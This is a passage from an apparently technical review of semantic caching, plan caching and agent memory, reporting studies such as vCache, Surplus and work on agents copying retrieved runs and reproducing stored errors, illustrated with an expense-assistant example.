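| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Classification prompts | 17.4% | 25.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Classification prompts, sorted by class | 38.9% | 36.4% |
| Mixture of data sets | 7.6% | 9.5% |

vCache kept to its budget in 14 of 15 combinations of stream and budget. The exception was the sorted stream at a budget of 2%, where the error rate reached about 2.9% in the worst run. Sorting breaks the assumption that requests are independent draws from one distribution, so this failure lies outside the guarantee.

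On the three shuffled streams, vCache was too cautious and made only 12–55% of the errors it was allowed. It never reused a stored answer that had fewer than four comparisons, and 33–64% of its decisions involved such an answer.

*MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but trains a better similarity measure that compares several embeddings per request. It reports more hits within the same budget, though in its main tests the measure had to be retrained for each data set. In a comparison by Cui and colleagues on web searches, the better measure raised the hit rate only from 3.01% to 3.17%. Surplus, which keeps the similarity measure but changes the decision rule, raised it from 2.87% to 5.95%. Cui and colleagues have an interest in that result, but the comparison suggests that a cache can gain a lot without a better similarity measure.

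### Learning from refusals

Surplus gets its extra hits by sharing evidence between paraphrases. If the model confirms that a stored answer also fits a reworded question, Surplus adds the new wording to the same group and applies the group's record to it. It then sorts requests into 48 bands by estimated risk and reuses answers starting with the safest bands, adding riskier ones until the expected errors approach the error budget.

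When a semantic cache declines to reuse a stored answer, the model generates a new one. Comparing the two shows whether reuse would have been safe, so the cache gets something close to a paired outcome without an extra model call. A skill gate usually gets no such evidence when it refuses a skill, which is why learned initiation sets suffer from pessimistic bias. A cache that has stopped reusing answers in a similarity band can resume as soon as new answers there start to match the stored ones.

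The cache gets no such evidence from its hits. Surplus therefore sends a random share $\phi$ of its would-be hits to the model as an audit. If $A$ of the audited answers turn out to be wrong, the estimated number of wrong answers it has already given out is

$$\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,A.$$

Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any order of requests, so it remains valid after a distribution shift. Surplus closes bands when estimated errors exceed the budget.

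A threshold calibrated only once lacks this protection. Cui and colleagues tested a method that set its threshold on the first 10% of a stream and then froze it, much as a developer certifies a skill before release. With a budget of 1% on the sorted stream, it gave wrong answers to 11–13% of requests. Surplus stayed within its budget in all 15 combinations. It exceeded its budget on the sorted stream when Cui and colleagues removed both the evidence from refusals and the running count of errors, but not when they removed only one of these.

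How much a cache saves depends on the traffic. In a test with a real model server and 2,000 chat prompts, Surplus answered 483 prompts without the model and vCache answered 327. At the highest load, Surplus cut the average waiting time by 32% and vCache cut it by 24%. The chat prompts favour caching because they include paraphrases that a language model wrote. In the web searches, 30% of queries had no equivalent in the stream, so no cache could have helped with them.

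### Agreeing with a model that is wrong

vCache's guarantee limits how often a stored answer disagrees with what the model would say now. If the model is usually wrong, a cache can keep that promise while giving out mostly wrong answers. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested this with its own version of vCache on tasks where the model alone was right only 8–38% of the time. Measured against reference answers, 62–92% of the hits were wrong, almost exactly the model's own error rate.

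The gate is not at fault when it reuses a wrong answer that the fallback would also have produced. That reuse has a marginal utility of zero, and it saves a call. It becomes harmful if people trust the stored answer because it has stayed in the cache, or if the model improves and the cache keeps returning the old wrong answer.

The results also depend on how agreement is defined. Cui and colleagues had two language models judge whether stored answers fitted new chat prompts. With the stricter judge, both caches served 44–62% as many hits as with the more lenient one. On web searches, the benchmark's labels were looser than human reviewers' judgements, so an error rate within 1% on those labels could be higher if users judged the answers.

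### Storing plans instead of answers

A stored plan can still work after a change that makes a stored answer wrong. For example, the plan "look up the rate for the date and multiply" works for both 3 May and 4 May. Qizheng Zhang, Michael Wornow and Kunle Olukotun use this idea in *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025). After an agent completes a task, their system removes details such as names and dates from the plan and stores the rest as a template under a keyword for the type of task. When a later task has the same keyword, a small, cheap model adapts the template to it. If no keyword matches, a large model plans from scratch.

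On average, this cut costs by about half and waiting time by just over a quarter, while keeping around 97% of the accuracy of planning with the large model. For the expense assistant, the cheaper planning is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.6 of a minute per claim, because losing three correct claims in every hundred takes up 60 minutes at 20 minutes each.

Because the small model adapts the template, plan caching repairs some bad matches that an answer cache would pass straight to the user. But the model can't repair a template that lacks a necessary step. A credit note filed under "hotel expense" would get a plan for claiming the amount as an expense, even though the company is owed that money.

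*Many Steps into One* also stores procedures, but it verifies each chain of reasoning before storing it and executes it again for each new question. Its accuracy was 25–65%, against 8–38% for the model alone. A cache of verified answers that required an exact repeat of the question improved very little on the model alone, since it could answer only 13% of queries in one step. The study did not test verified answers with similarity search, which would have been the more direct comparison with vCache.

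### Agents copy what they retrieve

Many agents store complete past runs and put the most similar ones in the prompt as examples. The agent is free to ignore these examples, but Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents follow them closely, so a bad example may do harm. The more similar the retrieved task is to the present one, the more similar the agent's output is to the stored output, an effect they call *experience-following*.

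Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, which wrote code to query health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a computer network. The correlation between task similarity and output similarity is weak evidence of copying on its own. Similar tasks often have similar correct solutions, and the researchers plotted running averages, which can rise together because the memory is growing. In a better test, they kept the same retrieved examples for the driving agent but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. Performance differed from the start, and the gap widened over time when the agent had been storing its runs with little or no checking. So the agent was using the stored outputs, including their mistakes.

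The main experiment compared four rules for adding new runs to memory. The agents began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks:

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

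Storing every run led to worse results than adding none, even though the larger memory offered closer matches. For the driving agent, tasks more similar to past ones had higher success only if the memory was clean. On health records, checking runs against the right answer before storing them more than doubled success compared with adding none. That check stands in for a careful human reviewer, and few deployed agents have one for every run. Using the language model to approve runs instead also helped a lot on health records, but the driving agent then did worse than with its original examples alone.

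Xiong and colleagues then let the agents delete runs. One rule removed a run if the agent had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the tasks it was used for had gone badly on average. Its effect depended on who judged the tasks:

| Judge of success | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the right answer | 38.9% → 42.7% | 50.9% → 51.8% | 63.3% → 67.7% |
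| Language model | 31.4% → 32.0% | 37.0% → 34.0% | 60.7% → 53.1% |

With a reliable judge, the deletion rule removed some poor examples that had passed the first check. A stored run can be correct for its own task but a poor example for tasks that look similar, and no check at the time of storage would reveal this. When the judge was unreliable, the rule also deleted good examples. Even with a reliable judge, the rule doesn't measure marginal utility, so it may delete a useful run that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks.

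Most of the memory turned out to be unnecessary. Deleting runs that the agent seldom retrieved reduced the health-records memory from 1,012 runs to 302 without lowering success. Combining both deletion rules left 248 runs and a success rate of 42.9%. (The printed formula for the combination deletes a run only if both rules apply, but such a small memory suggests that either was enough.)

### Errors that return in new summaries

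Deleting a bad entry may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call *error reproduction*. An agent draws a faulty rule from its past runs and stores it. The rule shapes later runs, and when the agent summarizes those runs, it may write the same rule again.

Suppose the expense assistant has stored the rule "copy the total at the bottom of the bill". It follows the rule on several Swiss bills, and the form accepts the totals. An employee notices the mistake and deletes the rule. The runs are still in memory, marked as successes, so the next summary of how to handle hotel bills will probably include the same rule.

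Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory, using three language models on three sets of simulated tasks. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks and then attempted tasks it hadn't seen. Average success was:

- 53.5% when the agent stored its runs
- 49.0% when it stored rules and summaries
- 49.3% when it stored both
- 59.9% when it stored runs and outcomes, wrote guidance for each task as needed, and then discarded the guidance

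The last design, Anti-Persistence, also chooses how to use past runs. The agent can read them directly, extract patterns or a strategy from successes, or extract warnings from failures. To choose, it averages each method's outcomes on similar past tasks, giving more weight to closer and more recent ones. If the nearest tasks aren't similar enough, it relies on overall results instead. Much as in SkillApt, the agent uses similarity to select which outcomes to consider, then bases its choice on those outcomes.

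This selector could account for part of the lead over the other designs. A more direct test kept the method for writing guidance and changed only whether the agent stored the result:

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

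Storing guidance did harm in all four cases, and far more with the weaker model. That supports discarding the guidance, but it doesn't show that the harm came from repeating earlier errors, because the guidance could also have been out of date or too general for the task.

The evidence for the loop itself is indirect. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks where the agent retrieved it. In most of the six settings they examined, rules written from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But an agent may retrieve some rules mainly on hard tasks, which would get both the old and new rules flagged even if neither contained an error. Wang and colleagues describe the result only as an association.

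Removing rules with poor records didn't reliably help. AutoRefine scores each stored skill by its success rate and how often the agent uses it, and regularly deletes the lowest-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues' version of it did worse than unpruned rules in six of nine settings, although it also wrote and retrieved skills differently. Having a stronger model screen rules before storage had mixed results. It raised success on shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Even good rules may interfere with an agent that already has guidance written for the task.

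### When the list of successes contains mistakes

One failure wrongly recorded as a success can let more cases of the same kind through a similarity gate. Suppose the expense assistant counts a claim as successful if the form accepts it. The first Swiss hotel bill has a similarity of 0.91 to a recorded domestic bill and just passes the gate. The assistant claims the wrong amount, the form accepts it, and the bill is recorded as a success. The next Swiss bill has a similarity of 0.99 to the first, so it passes too. A stricter threshold would have stopped the first bill, but one strict enough to stop the second would also block most good claims.

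An invented example shows how such mistakes build up when an agent copies its own runs. Suppose 80% of the stored runs are right, the agent copies wrong ones faithfully, and copying spoils 5% of the right ones. If each round of copies replaces the last, only 62% are right after five rounds. If a check after each round keeps 90% of the right runs and 25% of the wrong ones, about 98% of the runs kept after five rounds are right. Even an imperfect check helps this much because its effect accumulates over the rounds, as the errors did.

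That calculation assumes every wrong run has the same chance of being caught. A check that looks only for error messages from the form will catch none of the wrong claims for Swiss bills, however often it runs. Comparing the claim with the employee's bank statement would catch them, because the statement doesn't depend on the form or the assistant. The comparison may come weeks later, so the assistant has to remove the original entry and any later runs or summaries based on it.

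Random errors in the checks are less dangerous than consistent ones because they make correct reuse look risky, so the gate allows less reuse. If the checks repeatedly mark the same wrong answer as correct, the gate's confidence in that answer rises. Cui and colleagues tested random errors by flipping some of the labels that record whether a cache's reuse was correct. As the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 10%, Surplus's hit rate fell from 7.4% to 5.1% and vCache's from 4.9% to 4.1%. Surplus stayed within its error limit throughout.

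When checking the outcome of every task is impractical, the agent can use Surplus's audit on a random sample. If an employee checks 5% of the claims made with the skill and finds three wrong, an estimated 3 × 95/5 = 57 of the unchecked claims are also wrong. Because the employee found so few errors, the estimate has a standard error of about 34. Halving that standard error would require checking about 17% of claims.
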